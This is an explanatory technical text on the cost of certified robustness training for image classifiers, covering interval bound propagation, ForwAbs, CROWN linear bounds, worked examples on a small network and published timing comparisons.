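# The computational and memory cost of certified training losses

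## What a certified training step computes and how its cost is counted

Certified training methods train a neural network so that a computer can later prove, for individual inputs, that no small change to the input alters the network's prediction. Most of the work concerns image classifiers. A classifier with high accuracy on ordinary photographs will often mislabel one after changes to its pixel values that are too small to notice. Ordinary training gives no protection against this, because its loss depends only on the training images. Certified training minimises a proven upper bound on the loss over every allowed change to each image, or a loss built from such a bound. This requires extra computation, because the method computes new bounds for every image at every training step and often needs a longer training run. After training, each test image also needs a separate proof.

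Most published measurements come from one seven-layer network, CNN-7, and a few image collections, including CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images, each 32 by 32 pixels in colour, in 10 classes. TinyImageNet has images of 64 by 64 pixels in 200 classes. CNN-7 has five convolutional layers, a fully connected layer of 512 units and a final layer that outputs the class scores. On CIFAR-10 it has about 230,000 hidden units and 17 million parameters, which is small by modern standards.

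### The worst-case loss and its upper bound

The perturbation radius, ε, is the largest change allowed to each input value. On a CIFAR-10 image there are 3,072 such values (three colours per pixel), and all of them may move at once, each by up to ε in either direction. The usual radii are 2/255 and 8/255 of the pixel range for CIFAR-10, and 1/255 for TinyImageNet. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup*, write the goal of robust training as a min-max problem:

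$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

Here θ stands for the network's weights, x for an image, y for its correct class, δ for the change to the image and L for the loss, normally cross-entropy. The outer minimisation is ordinary gradient descent. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) points out that computing the inner maximisation exactly is as hard as verifying the network exactly, which is NP-complete for the networks in question. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, trace that result to a reduction from 3-SAT, a standard hard problem in logic. An exact method may need time exponential in the size of the network, and a training run would need the answer repeatedly for each of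 50,000 images. Every practical method therefore replaces the maximum with something faster to compute.

The replacement works through margins. If $z_j(x)$ is the network's score for class j, the margin against that class is

$$m_j(x) = z_y(x) - z_j(x),$$

the score of the correct class minus the score of the other one. (Some papers use the opposite sign.) The network classifies x correctly exactly when every margin is positive. Cross-entropy depends on the scores only through these margins:

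$$L = \log\Big(1 + \sum_{j \ne y} e^{-m_j(x)}\Big)$$

This expression falls whenever a margin rises. Suppose, then, that for each class we have a number $\underline{m}_j$ below which no allowed change can push the margin. Putting those numbers in place of the true margins gives a loss at least as large as the worst case:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L \;\le\; \log\Big(1 + \sum_{j \ne y} e^{-\underline{m}_j}\Big)$$

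The right-hand side is the certified loss in its basic form. With three classes and lower bounds of 2 and 0.5 on the two margins, the loss is about 0.56. Both bounds are positive, which certifies that no allowed change to the image alters its label. If the second bound were −1, the loss would be about 1.35 and the image would not be certified. The network might still be robust at that image, because the true margin could be well above its bound.

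Some slack would remain even with perfect bounds on each margin, because the formula adds up the worst case for every class, and these worst cases may not all occur at the same change δ. The margin bounds are usually the larger source of slack, and the methods differ mainly in how they compute them.

Several of the strongest recent methods compute bounds over only part of the allowed region, or mix the certified loss with the loss at an image found by an attack, so the loss they minimise is not an upper bound on the worst-case loss. Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2025), who retrained the main methods under common conditions for the benchmark *CTBENCH*, describe such losses as unsound but more effective. These losses do not weaken the guarantee, which comes from verifying the finished network.

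### Attacks and verifiers

An adversarial attack gives a lower bound on the inner maximum, because it computes the loss at a real input in the allowed region. The standard attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), starts somewhere in that region, repeatedly moves the image in the direction that raises the loss, and clips the result back into the region. If the attack finds no harmful input, one may still exist. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) gives an example with a handwritten eight and a small convolutional network. At ε = 0.1, an attack with 200 steps and 10 random restarts failed to change the label, but exhaustive search found an allowed change that made the network classify the eight as a two.

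Adversarial training, which fits the network to attacked images, has the same weakness. Mao and colleagues trained CNN-7 this way on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255. The network classified 88.67% of test images correctly and withstood strong attacks on 72.41%. But when they tried to verify the first ten images, with a limit of 1,000 seconds each, they certified none. The network may well be robust at many of those images, but nobody can prove it with a reasonable amount of computation.

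A verifier works from the other side. It computes lower bounds on the margins, hence an upper bound on the loss, and a positive bound on every margin is a proof. Verifiers come in two kinds:

- An incomplete verifier computes one set of bounds by a fast approximation. It never certifies an input wrongly, but when the bounds are too loose the result is "unknown".
- A complete verifier, given enough time, either proves the property or produces a counterexample. Most current ones use branch and bound, which splits an undecided problem into cases and bounds each case separately.

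The exact problem is hard because of the ReLU, the nonlinear unit in these networks, which outputs its input when that is positive and zero otherwise. A ReLU is stable if the computed bounds show that its input stays non-negative, or never rises above zero, under every allowed change. It then behaves as a linear function over the allowed region, passing its input on in the first case and outputting zero in the second. A ReLU is unstable if the bounds allow its input to fall on either side of zero. An incomplete verifier has to approximate unstable units, and a complete one may have to split them into separate on and off cases. With n unstable units, there are up to 2ⁿ on-off patterns to consider.

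The label "unstable" depends on the computed bounds, so more units count as unstable when the bounds are looser. Mao and colleagues made an upper and a lower estimate of the share of unstable units in CIFAR-10 networks at ε = 2/255. The upper estimate came from interval bound propagation (IBP), the bounding method that needs the least computation, which carries a lower and an upper bound for every neuron through the network. For the lower estimate, they sampled 50 random perturbations and counted the units that actually switched. In a network trained with IBP, the upper estimate was 1.26% and the lower was 0.97%. In one trained with MTL-IBP, which mixes the IBP loss with an attack loss, they were 3.42% and 1.53%. In CNN-7, 3.42% of the hidden units is nearly 7,900 units, far too many to enumerate their activation patterns.

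The choice of verifier can decide whether a network looks robust. For the IBP-trained network, interval bounds alone certified 54.22% of test images, and the complete verifier MN-BaB raised that only to 55.99%. For the MTL-IBP network, interval bounds certified 0.62% and MN-BaB certified 64.41%, so checking with interval bounds alone would have made the better of the two networks look worthless. Attacks failed on 67.69% of the images for the MTL-IBP network, which leaves about 3% with neither a proof nor a counterexample.

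That remainder exists because complete verifiers run under a time limit. Gowal and colleagues allowed their exact solver ten minutes per image, then tried a relaxation that takes less computation, and counted the image as attackable if both failed. Certified accuracy, the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and the verifier proves robust, therefore depends on the verifier and its time limit.

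### Why the bound must be differentiable

A verifier only has to return an answer, but a training loss also has to indicate how each weight should change. Training therefore needs bounds that are "efficient and differentiable", as Xu, Shi and colleagues (2020) put it in *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond*. A yes-or-no certificate is not usefully differentiable, since a tiny change in the weights almost never flips it and its gradient is zero nearly everywhere. A lower bound on a margin changes with the weights, so gradient descent can raise it. The bound does not have to be tight to be useful, because training can change the network until the bound is tighter. Branch and bound is mainly too slow, because its running time is unpredictable and can reach minutes for a single image, while a training step has to process a batch of a hundred or more in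 a fraction of a second.

Computing gradients also takes memory. For a layer that multiplies its input vector v by a weight matrix W, the backward pass needs v to compute the gradient for W, so the program must keep v in memory until the backward pass reaches that layer. In certified training the layers process bounds as well as ordinary values, and the program must keep those intermediate results too, for every layer and every image in the batch. A program that only evaluates a bound can free many of them as it goes, so a bound computation that fits easily on a GPU at test time may not fit during training.

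### The units of account

The literature measures cost in several units:

| Unit | What it counts |
|---|---|
| r | One ordinary propagation through the network, without bounds |
| T | One ordinary training step: a forward pass and a backward pass |
| K | The number of classes: 10 for CIFAR-10, 200 for TinyImageNet |
| M | The gradient steps of an attack, restarts included: 3 restarts of 8 steps make M = 24 |
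| Peak GPU memory | The most memory in use at any moment of the computation |
| Epoch | One pass over the whole training set |
| Seconds per verified input | The time a verifier spends on one test image |

Complexity arguments usually use r, and comparisons between training methods usually use T. For example, Mao and colleagues count (M + 1)T per step for adversarial training, because each attack step needs its own forward and backward pass before the weights can change. With M = 24, that is 25T.

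Training times are easier to compare across machines as multiples of T than in seconds. Xu and colleagues reported 11.89 seconds per epoch for ordinary training of CNN-7 on CIFAR-10, using four Nvidia GTX 1080 Ti cards and batches of 256 images. A year later, Shi and colleagues reported 30.0 seconds for nearly the same network on a single RTX 2080 Ti. These times are of little use for estimating times on present hardware, but dividing a certified method's time by the ordinary time on the same machine gives a usable ratio. The ratio is approximate, since a GPU may run some operations more efficiently than others.

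A training step that exceeds the GPU's memory cannot finish, whereas a slow step only finishes later, so tables of training costs contain some entries that read "out of memory". Peak memory can mean either the memory allocated to data or the larger amount reserved from the GPU. In one verification run by Vorobyov and Ilyushin, the software library had allocated at most 26,826 MB to data but had reserved 30,874 MB. The common way around the memory limit is gradient accumulation, in which the program splits a batch into smaller pieces, processes them one after another and adds up their gradients before changing the weights. This lowers the peak but means less work is done in parallel. Shi and colleagues used it wherever a run would not otherwise fit on one card.

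### From one step to the total

For a single network, these quantities combine as follows:

**total cost = cost per step × steps per epoch × epochs + cost of verification**

The IBP baseline of Shi and colleagues illustrates the first term. With 50,000 images and batches of 128, an epoch of CIFAR-10 has 391 steps. The baseline trained for 160 epochs on one RTX 2080 Ti. One epoch of ordinary training took 30.0 seconds, and the other 159, which used interval bounds, took 54.8 seconds each, or about 0.14 seconds per step. The total was roughly 8,750 seconds, just under two and a half hours. Because total time is the product of epochs, steps per epoch and time per step, a method with fast steps can still take long to train if it needs thousands of epochs, which a comparison of step times alone would not show.

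Verification took little time in that case because Shi and colleagues tested their networks with interval bounds only, but it can account for most of the computing time. When Mao and colleagues trained CNN-7 with IBP at ε = 2/255 on a single Nvidia L4, training took about 12,000 seconds. Certifying the 10,000 test images took about 130,000 seconds, an average of 13 seconds per image and more than ten times the training time. They used the complete verifier only for images that faster methods left undecided. A training run has a fixed number of steps, while verification time depends on how many hard images remain and how long one is willing to wait for each.

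The formula also leaves out the search for good settings. Certified training is sensitive to choices such as the learning rate, the number of epochs over which ε grows and the weight of each part of the loss, and each combination tried requires another training run. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, budgeted 300 trials for each method on each benchmark. To limit the computation, they scored the trials with incomplete verifiers and used complete verification only on a handful of the best networks. A research group that wants to compare methods fairly therefore has to count the training term hundreds of times, so saving a few minutes per run can save hours in total.

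## Interval bounds: about two forward passes per step

Interval bound propagation is the least demanding bounding method and is still widely used. In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) place it at the core of all recent state-of-the-art certified training. The method starts with a box of allowed images, in which every input value is within ε of its original. It then computes a box for each layer's outputs from the previous layer's box. A box holds two numbers per neuron, while an ordinary forward pass holds one.

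### Affine layers and ReLUs

Nearly all the arithmetic in a network happens in its affine layers, which compute z = Wv + b from an input vector v. Fully connected layers have this form, and so do convolutions, whose matrix W is mostly zeros and repeated values. Suppose each input $v_i$ lies between $l_i$ and $u_i$. To make an output as small as possible, set each input to its lower limit where the weight is positive and to its upper limit where the weight is negative. Let $W^+$ be W with its negative entries replaced by zero, and $W^-$ be W with its positive entries replaced by zero. The bounds on the outputs are then

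$$l' = W^+ l + W^- u + b, \qquad u' = W^+ u + W^- l + b.$$

These bounds are exact for a single layer, because some corner of the input box attains each of them. The formula contains four matrix products, while an ordinary pass contains one. Half of the multiplications are by zero, because each weight is non-zero in only one of the two split matrices, but a GPU's standard matrix routines still perform them.

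Gowal and colleagues reduce the four products to two by describing each interval by its centre μ and its radius ρ, which is half its width:

$$\mu = \tfrac{1}{2}(l+u), \quad \rho = \tfrac{1}{2}(u-l), \qquad \mu' = W\mu + b, \quad \rho' = |W|\,\rho.$$

Here |W| is the matrix of absolute values of the entries of W. If each input i moves by at most $\rho_i$, an output moves by at most the sum of the $\rho_i$, each multiplied by the absolute value of its weight. The second product computes this sum. The new bounds are μ′ − ρ′ and μ′ + ρ′, which equal the bounds from the split weights because $W = W^+ + W^-$ and $|W| = W^+ - W^-$.

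Bounding the output of a ReLU requires no multiplication. The output never falls when the input rises, so applying the ReLU to both endpoints turns the interval [l, u] into [max(l, 0), max(u, 0)]. The same method works for other increasing functions, such as the sigmoid. The lower-and-upper form is convenient for these functions, so a program switches between the two forms at every layer, which takes a few additions per neuron.

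ReLUs account for little of the computation in CNN-7. An ordinary forward pass on one CIFAR-10 image takes about 151 million multiplications and about 230,000 ReLU evaluations. With intervals, these rise to about 301 million and 460,000.

The backward pass roughly doubles too, because the gradient passes back through both products. The absolute value adds little computation, since its derivative is the sign of each weight. Melis and colleagues, extending a cost table by Mao and colleagues, therefore put a training step with interval bounds at 2T, where T is the cost of an ordinary step.

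### A network worked by hand

Take a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of two ReLUs each, one output and no biases:

$$W_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ -3 & 4 \end{pmatrix}, \quad W_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & -2 \\ 2 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \quad W_3 = \begin{pmatrix} -2 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The input is (0, 1) and ε is 2, far larger than in practice, to keep the numbers whole.

| Stage | Centre | Radius | Intervals |
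|---|---|---|---|
| Input | (0, 1) | (2, 2) | [−2, 2], [−1, 3] |
| After W₁ | (1, 4) | (6, 14) | [−5, 7], [−10, 18] |
| After the first ReLUs | (3.5, 9) | (3.5, 9) | [0, 7], [0, 18] |
| After W₂ | (−4, 16) | (32, 16) | [−36, 28], [0, 32] |
| After the second ReLUs | (14, 16) | (14, 16) | [0, 28], [0, 32] |
| Output | −12 | 44 | [−56, 32] |

For example, the radius of 14 in the second row is 3 × 2 + 4 × 2, where 3 and 4 are the absolute values of the weights −3 and 4. The final interval means that no allowed change can push the output below −56 or above 32.

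At the unperturbed input the output is 6. The network is small enough to work out the exact output range, which is −33 to about 18.9, so the interval is valid but 70% too wide. To reach the interval's lower bound of −56, the first unit of the second hidden layer would have to output 28 while the second output 0. But the first unit can output 28 only if the two units feeding it output 7 and 0, and the second unit would then output 14. Interval bounds miss this dependence because they track each neuron's range separately. The excess width tends to grow from layer to layer, which is one reason training with these bounds takes many epochs.

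### The last layer and the number of classes

The certified loss needs a lower bound on each margin, which is the correct class's score minus another class's score. Subtracting the upper bound on the other score from the lower bound on the correct class's score gives a valid bound, but it loses information when both scores depend on the same neurons. Suppose a neuron h lies in [1, 2], the correct class scores 3h and another class scores 2h. The separate bounds give a margin of at least 3 − 4 = −1, which is too low to certify that the correct class scores higher. But the margin equals h, so it is at least 1.

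Gowal and colleagues avoid the loss of tightness by merging the subtraction into the last layer. If $w_y$ and $w_j$ are the rows of the last weight matrix for the correct class and for class j, the margin is an affine function of the last hidden layer, with weights $w_y - w_j$. The program builds a matrix of these differences and applies the centre-and-radius rule to it as to any other layer. Images with different labels need different matrices, but each matrix has no more rows than the original.

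The number of classes, K, affects only the last layer. In CNN-7 that layer takes 512 multiplications per class, or 5,120 of the 151 million with 10 classes. With 200 classes it would take 102,400, still less than a tenth of one percent. An ordinary forward pass has the same K rows in its last layer, so this growth is already part of r, the computation required for one ordinary propagation. Every earlier layer has two numbers per neuron regardless of K. The total is therefore O(r), with a constant of about two.

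Interval bounds take only about two forward passes per step, which let Gowal and colleagues train a wide residual network on all 1,000 ImageNet classes, with images reduced to 64 by 64 pixels. At ε = 1/255, they certified 6.13% of the validation images. This is low, but a classifier that gave every image the same label would reach 0.1%.

### The clean pass and batch normalisation

Many training steps also run a third forward pass, on the unperturbed images, to compute the ordinary loss. Gowal and colleagues minimise a weighted sum of the ordinary loss and the certified loss. The weight on the ordinary loss starts at 1 and falls during training, usually to one half. The ordinary loss requires a separate pass because the centre of a box stops matching the unperturbed activations after the first ReLU. In the worked network, the first hidden layer outputs (1, 4) for the unperturbed input, while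 the centre of its box is (3.5, 9).

Batch normalisation is another reason for the extra pass. CNN-7 usually applies it before each ReLU. It subtracts a mean from each channel, divides by a standard deviation, and then applies a learned scale and shift. Once the mean and standard deviation are fixed, this is an affine layer with one weight per channel. Propagating an interval through it then takes almost no computation, because the centre is transformed as usual and the radius is multiplied by the absolute value of the scale divided by the standard deviation.

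The difficulty is choosing the mean and standard deviation. In ordinary training they come from the current batch, but a certified training step has several versions of that batch: the clean images, the attacked images (if the method uses an attack) and the two ends of every interval. Mao and colleagues recommend computing the statistics from the clean images and reusing them for the interval bounds. The step then includes a clean pass even if the ordinary loss has zero weight. In *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness*, De Palma, Durand and colleagues (2024) use statistics from the attacked images when their loss includes an attack, and from the clean images when they train on interval bounds alone.

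Mao and colleagues found two recurring faults in earlier implementations. First, when accumulating gradients, some programs computed separate statistics for each piece of the batch, although the quality of the statistics depends heavily on how many images they are computed from. Mao and colleagues instead compute statistics for the full batch first, which adds little time because a forward pass is much faster than a full update. Second, programs changed statistics within a single step, using running averages for the attack and the certified loss but batch statistics for the ordinary loss. The two losses were therefore computed on slightly different networks, which made it impossible to train on a mixture of them. Setting the statistics once per batch fixes this.

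### Measured training times

Xu and colleagues timed ordinary training and interval training on four network designs and two datasets, using four GTX 1080 Ti cards. For TinyImageNet, they used batches of 100 images instead of 256.

| Dataset | Network | Ordinary, seconds per epoch | Interval bounds, seconds per epoch | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CNN-7 | 11.89 | 22.23 | 1.87 |
| CIFAR-10 | DenseNet | 22.07 | 54.40 | 2.46 |
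| CIFAR-10 | WideResNet | 19.39 | 43.65 | 2.25 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNeXt | 14.78 | 32.44 | 2.20 |
| TinyImageNet | CNN-7 | 56.70 | 112.09 | 1.98 |
| TinyImageNet | DenseNet | 135.17 | 318.77 | 2.36 |
| TinyImageNet | WideResNet | 133.11 | 407.74 | 3.06 |
| TinyImageNet | ResNeXt | 92.63 | 191.34 | 2.07 |

For WideResNet on CIFAR-10, the paper reports a ratio of 2.55, but its times give 43.65/19.39 = 2.25, the figure used here. The error does not affect the range of ratios, 1.87 to 3.06.

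Six of the eight ratios lie between about 1.9 and 2.4, close to the estimate of two passes. A ratio below 2 is possible because part of an ordinary step, such as loading images and updating the weights, does not double. A clean pass for batch normalisation raises the ratio, as do the many small operations on each neuron, which take longer on a GPU than their share of the arithmetic suggests. With 200 classes instead of 10, the ratio is higher for two of the networks and lower for the other two, so the number of classes has no visible effect. Peak memory grows by a similar factor of 1.6 to 2.55.

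These ratios assume well-optimised code. Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz (2024) wrote their own interval library, BoundFlow, for *FullCert*, which aims to certify a model against tampering with its training data as well as its test inputs. They needed intervals in places that standard software does not support. They give the same complexity argument, that lower and upper bounds add only a constant factor. But on an Nvidia Titan RTX, 100 epochs of a two-layer network on a toy dataset of points in the plane took 7.6 seconds with intervals and 0.5 seconds without, a factor of 15. On images of the handwritten digits 1 and 7, an epoch took 2 seconds with intervals and 0.38 without, a factor of about 5.

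Lorenz and colleagues attribute the gap to their library, which is less optimised than PyTorch, the standard software they compared it with. This probably explains most of the gap on the toy dataset, where the arithmetic is tiny and fixed overheads dominate. But their method also does more work. Tampered training data can alter the weights, so the weights and gradients are intervals too, and multiplying an interval matrix by an interval vector takes three products instead of the two in ordinary interval training. The factors of 5 and 15 therefore show that implementation can matter, but they are not estimates of how much computation interval bounds require in certified training.

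### ForwAbs: a penalty that costs one evaluation

Two extra evaluations add relatively little time to a method that already runs a ten-step attack on every batch. They add proportionally more to single-step training, which De Palma and colleagues set out to improve. Adversarial training with single-step attacks is fast but prone to catastrophic overfitting, in which the network learns to withstand the single-step attack while its accuracy under stronger attacks collapses to nearly zero. Adding an interval loss can prevent this, but it takes up much of the time saved by using a single-step attack.

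Their alternative, ForwAbs (short for "forward pass in absolute value"), keeps only the radius half of the interval computation and leaves out the ReLUs. It starts from the width of the first layer's intervals and multiplies by absolute weights from there on:

$$\bar\delta^1 = 2\epsilon\,|W_1|\,\mathbf{1}, \qquad \bar\delta^k = |W_k|\,\bar\delta^{k-1}$$

Here **1** is a vector of ones. The training loss is the loss on the attacked image plus a coefficient λ times the sum of the entries of $\bar\delta^n$, where n is the last layer. A ReLU can narrow an interval but never widen it, so $\bar\delta^n$ is at least as large as the widths of the interval bounds at the output. The two are equal if every ReLU passes its input through unchanged. In the worked network, the successive values of $\bar\delta$ are (12, 28), (104, 52) and 260, while the interval bounds have widths (12, 28), (64, 32) and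 88.

ForwAbs does not provide an upper bound on the worst-case loss, because the width of an interval does not show where it lies. The intervals [1, 3] and [−3, −1] both have width 2, but a margin in the first is certified and a margin in the second is an error. The width depends only on ε and the weights (and, with batch normalisation, the statistics of the batch), not on the image, so ForwAbs acts as a penalty on the network as a whole. The width can still be used to prove bounds on the outputs, because no allowed change moves an output by more than half of $\bar\delta^n$. For the worked network that gives 6 ± 130, which is valid but far weaker than [−56, 32].

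De Palma and colleagues timed the methods on a GTX 1080 Ti, training an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10. ForwAbs took only slightly longer than N-FGSM, the single-step attack with random noise that it builds on. Methods that added a true interval loss to the same attack took almost as long as training with a five-step attack. When tuned to shrink the interval loss at ε = 8/255, ForwAbs reduced it to roughly the level of MTL-IBP, which computes the actual bounds. An ordinary penalty on the sum of absolute weights did not achieve this, so the layer-by-layer product evidently matters.

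They also trained CNN-7 on CIFAR-10 for 160 epochs. They measured accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard suite of strong attacks, and the share of test images that interval bounds alone could certify:

| ε | Training method | Accuracy under attack | Certified by interval bounds | Interval loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | N-FGSM | 37.76% | 0% | 1,910,000 |
| 8/255 | N-FGSM with ForwAbs | 37.92% | 0% | 20,500 |
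| 8/255 | Ten-step attack | 40.14% | 0% | 979,000 |
| 8/255 | Interval bounds only | 29.43% | 29.02% | 1.92 |
| 24/255 | N-FGSM | 0.23% | 0% | 3,310,000 |
| 24/255 | N-FGSM with ForwAbs | 14.39% | 0.46% | 8.73 |
| 24/255 | Ten-step attack | 15.14% | 0% | 26,000 |
| 24/255 | Interval bounds only | 16.73% | 16.56% | 2.22 |

At the larger radius, ForwAbs prevented the collapse and came close to the ten-step attack, but accuracy on clean images fell from 57.46% to 30.15%. At the smaller radius, N-FGSM had not collapsed, and ForwAbs changed little. ForwAbs did not replace the interval loss as a way to obtain certificates at either radius. It cut the interval loss at 8/255 by a factor of more than 90, but the remaining loss was still about 10,000 times that of the network trained on interval bounds.

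These coefficients were tuned for accuracy under attack, and a stronger penalty can produce certificates. On a five-layer network, a coefficient of 10 gave high certified accuracy with interval bounds but poor accuracy under attack, so De Palma and colleagues chose 10⁻⁸. The coefficients in their main experiments ranged from 10⁻²⁴ to 10⁻⁸. They are this small because the product of absolute weights can become very large in a deep network. ForwAbs saves an evaluation at every step, but finding a coefficient that works may take many more trial runs.

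## Linear bounds: a backward pass that grows with the number of outputs

Interval bounds become too wide because they ignore dependences between neurons. Linear bounds keep many of these dependences by enclosing each output between two linear functions of the input that hold for every allowed change to the input. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) introduced CROWN, the best-known way to compute them. CROWN works backwards from the outputs to the input, and bounding each output takes about as much arithmetic as an ordinary pass through the network.

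### Two lines around a ReLU

Only unstable ReLUs need an approximation. Suppose that earlier computation has placed the input z of a ReLU between l and u, with l < 0 < u. CROWN encloses the unit between two lines:

$$\alpha z \;\le\; \max(z,0) \;\le\; \frac{u}{u-l}\,(z-l), \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1$$

The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph, from 0 at z = l to u at z = u. No valid upper line lies below it anywhere on the interval. The lower line passes through the origin, and any slope α from 0 to 1 is valid. Replacing the ReLU with these two lines is called a linear relaxation.

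CROWN chooses the α that leaves the smallest area between the lower line and the ReLU. That area is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(\alpha l^2 + (1-\alpha)u^2\big),$$

which changes linearly with α, so the minimum is always at one of the two ends. The best slope is 1 if u is larger than |l|, and 0 otherwise. For a unit whose input lies in [−5, 7], slope 1 leaves an area of 12.5 and slope 0 leaves 24.5, so CROWN takes slope 1.

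An earlier method, Fast-Lin, gave the lower line the same slope as the upper one. Zhang and colleagues compared it with CROWN on fully connected networks for MNIST (images of handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10. On the larger networks, CROWN certified radii that were 19% to 26% larger on average, in at most about twice the time. Fast-Lin is faster because equal slopes let the lower and upper bounds share one set of coefficients.

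### The backward pass step by step

The program keeps a coefficient matrix A and a vector of constants d. A has one row per bounded output and one column per neuron of the current layer. At every stage, the outputs f satisfy f ≥ Av + d, where v holds the values of the current layer. For lower bounds, the steps are:

1. Start at the outputs with the identity matrix for A and zero for d. The inequality then reads f ≥ f.
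2. At an affine layer z = Wv + b, substitute the right-hand side for z. The new matrix is AW, and d grows by Ab.
3. At a ReLU layer, check the sign of each coefficient. A positive coefficient takes the lower line. A negative one takes the upper line, because multiplying by a negative number turns an upper bound into a lower bound. Multiply the coefficient by the slope of its line, and add the coefficient times the line's intercept to d.
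4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the columns of A correspond to the input values.
5. Minimise the resulting linear function over the box of allowed inputs.

The last step needs no search. Each input value moves to whichever end of its range makes its term smallest, which for the unperturbed input x₀ and a single row of A gives

$$\underline{f} = A x_0 - \epsilon \sum_i |A_i| + d.$$

For an upper bound, the program takes the opposite line at each unstable ReLU and maximises at the end. Certified training needs only lower bounds on the margins, so skipping the upper bounds halves the computation. As with intervals, the program merges the subtraction of class scores into the last layer, so each row of A represents a margin.

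Rows can have different signs in the same column, so one margin may use a neuron's upper line while another uses its lower line. Each row therefore needs its own set of slopes.

### The worked network again

As before, the weight matrices are

$$W_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ -3 & 4 \end{pmatrix}, \quad W_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & -2 \\ 2 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \quad W_3 = \begin{pmatrix} -2 & 1 \end{pmatrix},$$

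with input (0, 1) and ε = 2. The interval pass has already bounded the input of every ReLU. With lower slope 0 for unstable units, the lines are:

| Unit | Interval | Upper line | Lower line |
|---|---|---|---|
| First layer, unit 1 | [−5, 7] | 0.583z + 2.917 | 0 |
| First layer, unit 2 | [−10, 18] | 0.643z + 6.429 | 0 |
| Second layer, unit 1 | [−36, 28] | 0.4375z + 15.75 | 0 |
| Second layer, unit 2 | [0, 32] | z | z |

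The last unit is stable, so both of its lines equal the ReLU itself. The backward pass then runs as follows, once for the lower bound and once for the upper:

| Step | A, lower | d, lower | A, upper | d, upper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (1) | 0 | (1) | 0 |
| Multiply by W₃ | (−2, 1) | 0 | (−2, 1) | 0 |
| Second ReLUs | (−0.875, 1) | −31.5 | (0, 1) | 0 |
| Multiply by W₂ | (−1.5, 2.75) | −31.5 | (2, 1) | 0 |
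| First ReLUs | (−0.875, 0) | −35.875 | (1.167, 0.643) | 12.262 |
| Multiply by W₁ | (−1.75, −0.875) | −35.875 | (0.405, 3.738) | 12.262 |

In the third row, for example, the coefficient −2 is negative, so the lower bound uses the upper line, which gives −2 × (0.4375z + 15.75) = −0.875z − 31.5. The final lower bound is −0.875 − 2 × (1.75 + 0.875) − 35.875 = −42, and the final upper bound is 3.738 + 2 × (0.405 + 3.738) + 12.262, or about 24.29.

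The output therefore lies in [−42, 24.29], which is 28% wider than the exact range, compared with 70% for intervals. The improvement in the lower bound comes from multiplying by W₂. The first unit of the first layer feeds both units of the second layer. Its coefficient is −0.875 × 4 = −3.5 through one and 1 × 2 = 2 through the other, for a total of −1.5. Interval bounds don't capture this cancellation because they use the worst case of each path separately.

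For one row, multiplying by W₃, W₂ and W₁ takes 2, 4 and 4 scalar multiplications, 10 in total. An ordinary forward pass also takes 10, since both passes use each weight once. The slopes and intercepts add a few multiplications per neuron, which matter in a network this small but not in one with wide layers. Computing both the lower and upper bounds takes 20 multiplications by weights, and the interval pass that bounded the hidden units took 16.

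If the network had ten outputs, A would have ten rows. Multiplying every row by W₂ and W₁ would take 80 multiplications, compared with 8 for an ordinary pass through those two layers.

### Why the smallest area can give a worse bound

The example used slope 0, but CROWN's area rule would choose slope 1 for both units of the first layer. With the same hidden intervals, the choice of lower slope changes the result considerably:

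| Method | Output bounds | Width |
|---|---|---|
| Exact range | [−33, 18.9] | 51.9 |
| Linear bounds, lower slope 0 | [−42, 24.29] | 66.3 |
| Interval bounds | [−56, 32] | 88 |
| Linear bounds, smallest area (CROWN) | [−66, 24.29] | 90.3 |
| Linear bounds, equal slopes (Fast-Lin) | [−56.18, 50.38] | 106.6 |

When the lower line has slope 0, linear bounds are never looser than the interval bounds they start from, because both lines stay between the unit's smallest and largest outputs. A lower line with slope 1 can give looser bounds. For the unit with interval [−10, 18], it allows an output of −10, although a ReLU never outputs a negative number. The area rule treats each unit separately and doesn't account for how that unit's error combines with the rest of the network.

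A slope of 7/88 for the second unit of the first layer would raise the lower bound from −42 to −40.69, so slope 0 is not the best choice here either. Some verifiers use an optimiser to search for good slopes, but Xu and colleagues note that such refinements typically require much more computation.

### Four ways to bound the hidden layers

A row of A moves through the network much as a gradient does in backpropagation. Both are multiplied by the weights of each affine layer and by a factor for each ReLU, which is 0 or 1 for a gradient and a slope between 0 and 1 for a bound. Backpropagation starts from a single number, the loss, so it computes one value per neuron, while the bound computation needs one value per neuron for each output. If an ordinary pass takes time r, bounding K margins takes O(Kr) time.

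This count assumes that l and u are already known for every hidden neuron. The four common ways to obtain them differ greatly in how much computation they require.

The original form of CROWN also uses the backward pass for the hidden layers. It treats each layer in turn as the output and carries one row back to the input for each neuron in that layer. If the network has N neurons that need bounds, the total is O(Nr). Zhang and colleagues give the time as O(m²n³) for a fully connected network with m layers of n neurons. Bounding layer k requires multiplying an n × n coefficient matrix through about k weight matrices, at n³ multiplications each, and summing over the m layers gives the m²n³. An ordinary pass takes mn² multiplications, so CROWN needs on the order of mn times as many, where mn is the number of neurons.

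The actual ratio for CNN-7, which has 230,000 hidden units, is lower than that because the early layers need only short backward passes and each convolutional neuron depends on only part of the image. But even one thousandth of 230,000 would still be 230 passes per image at every training step.

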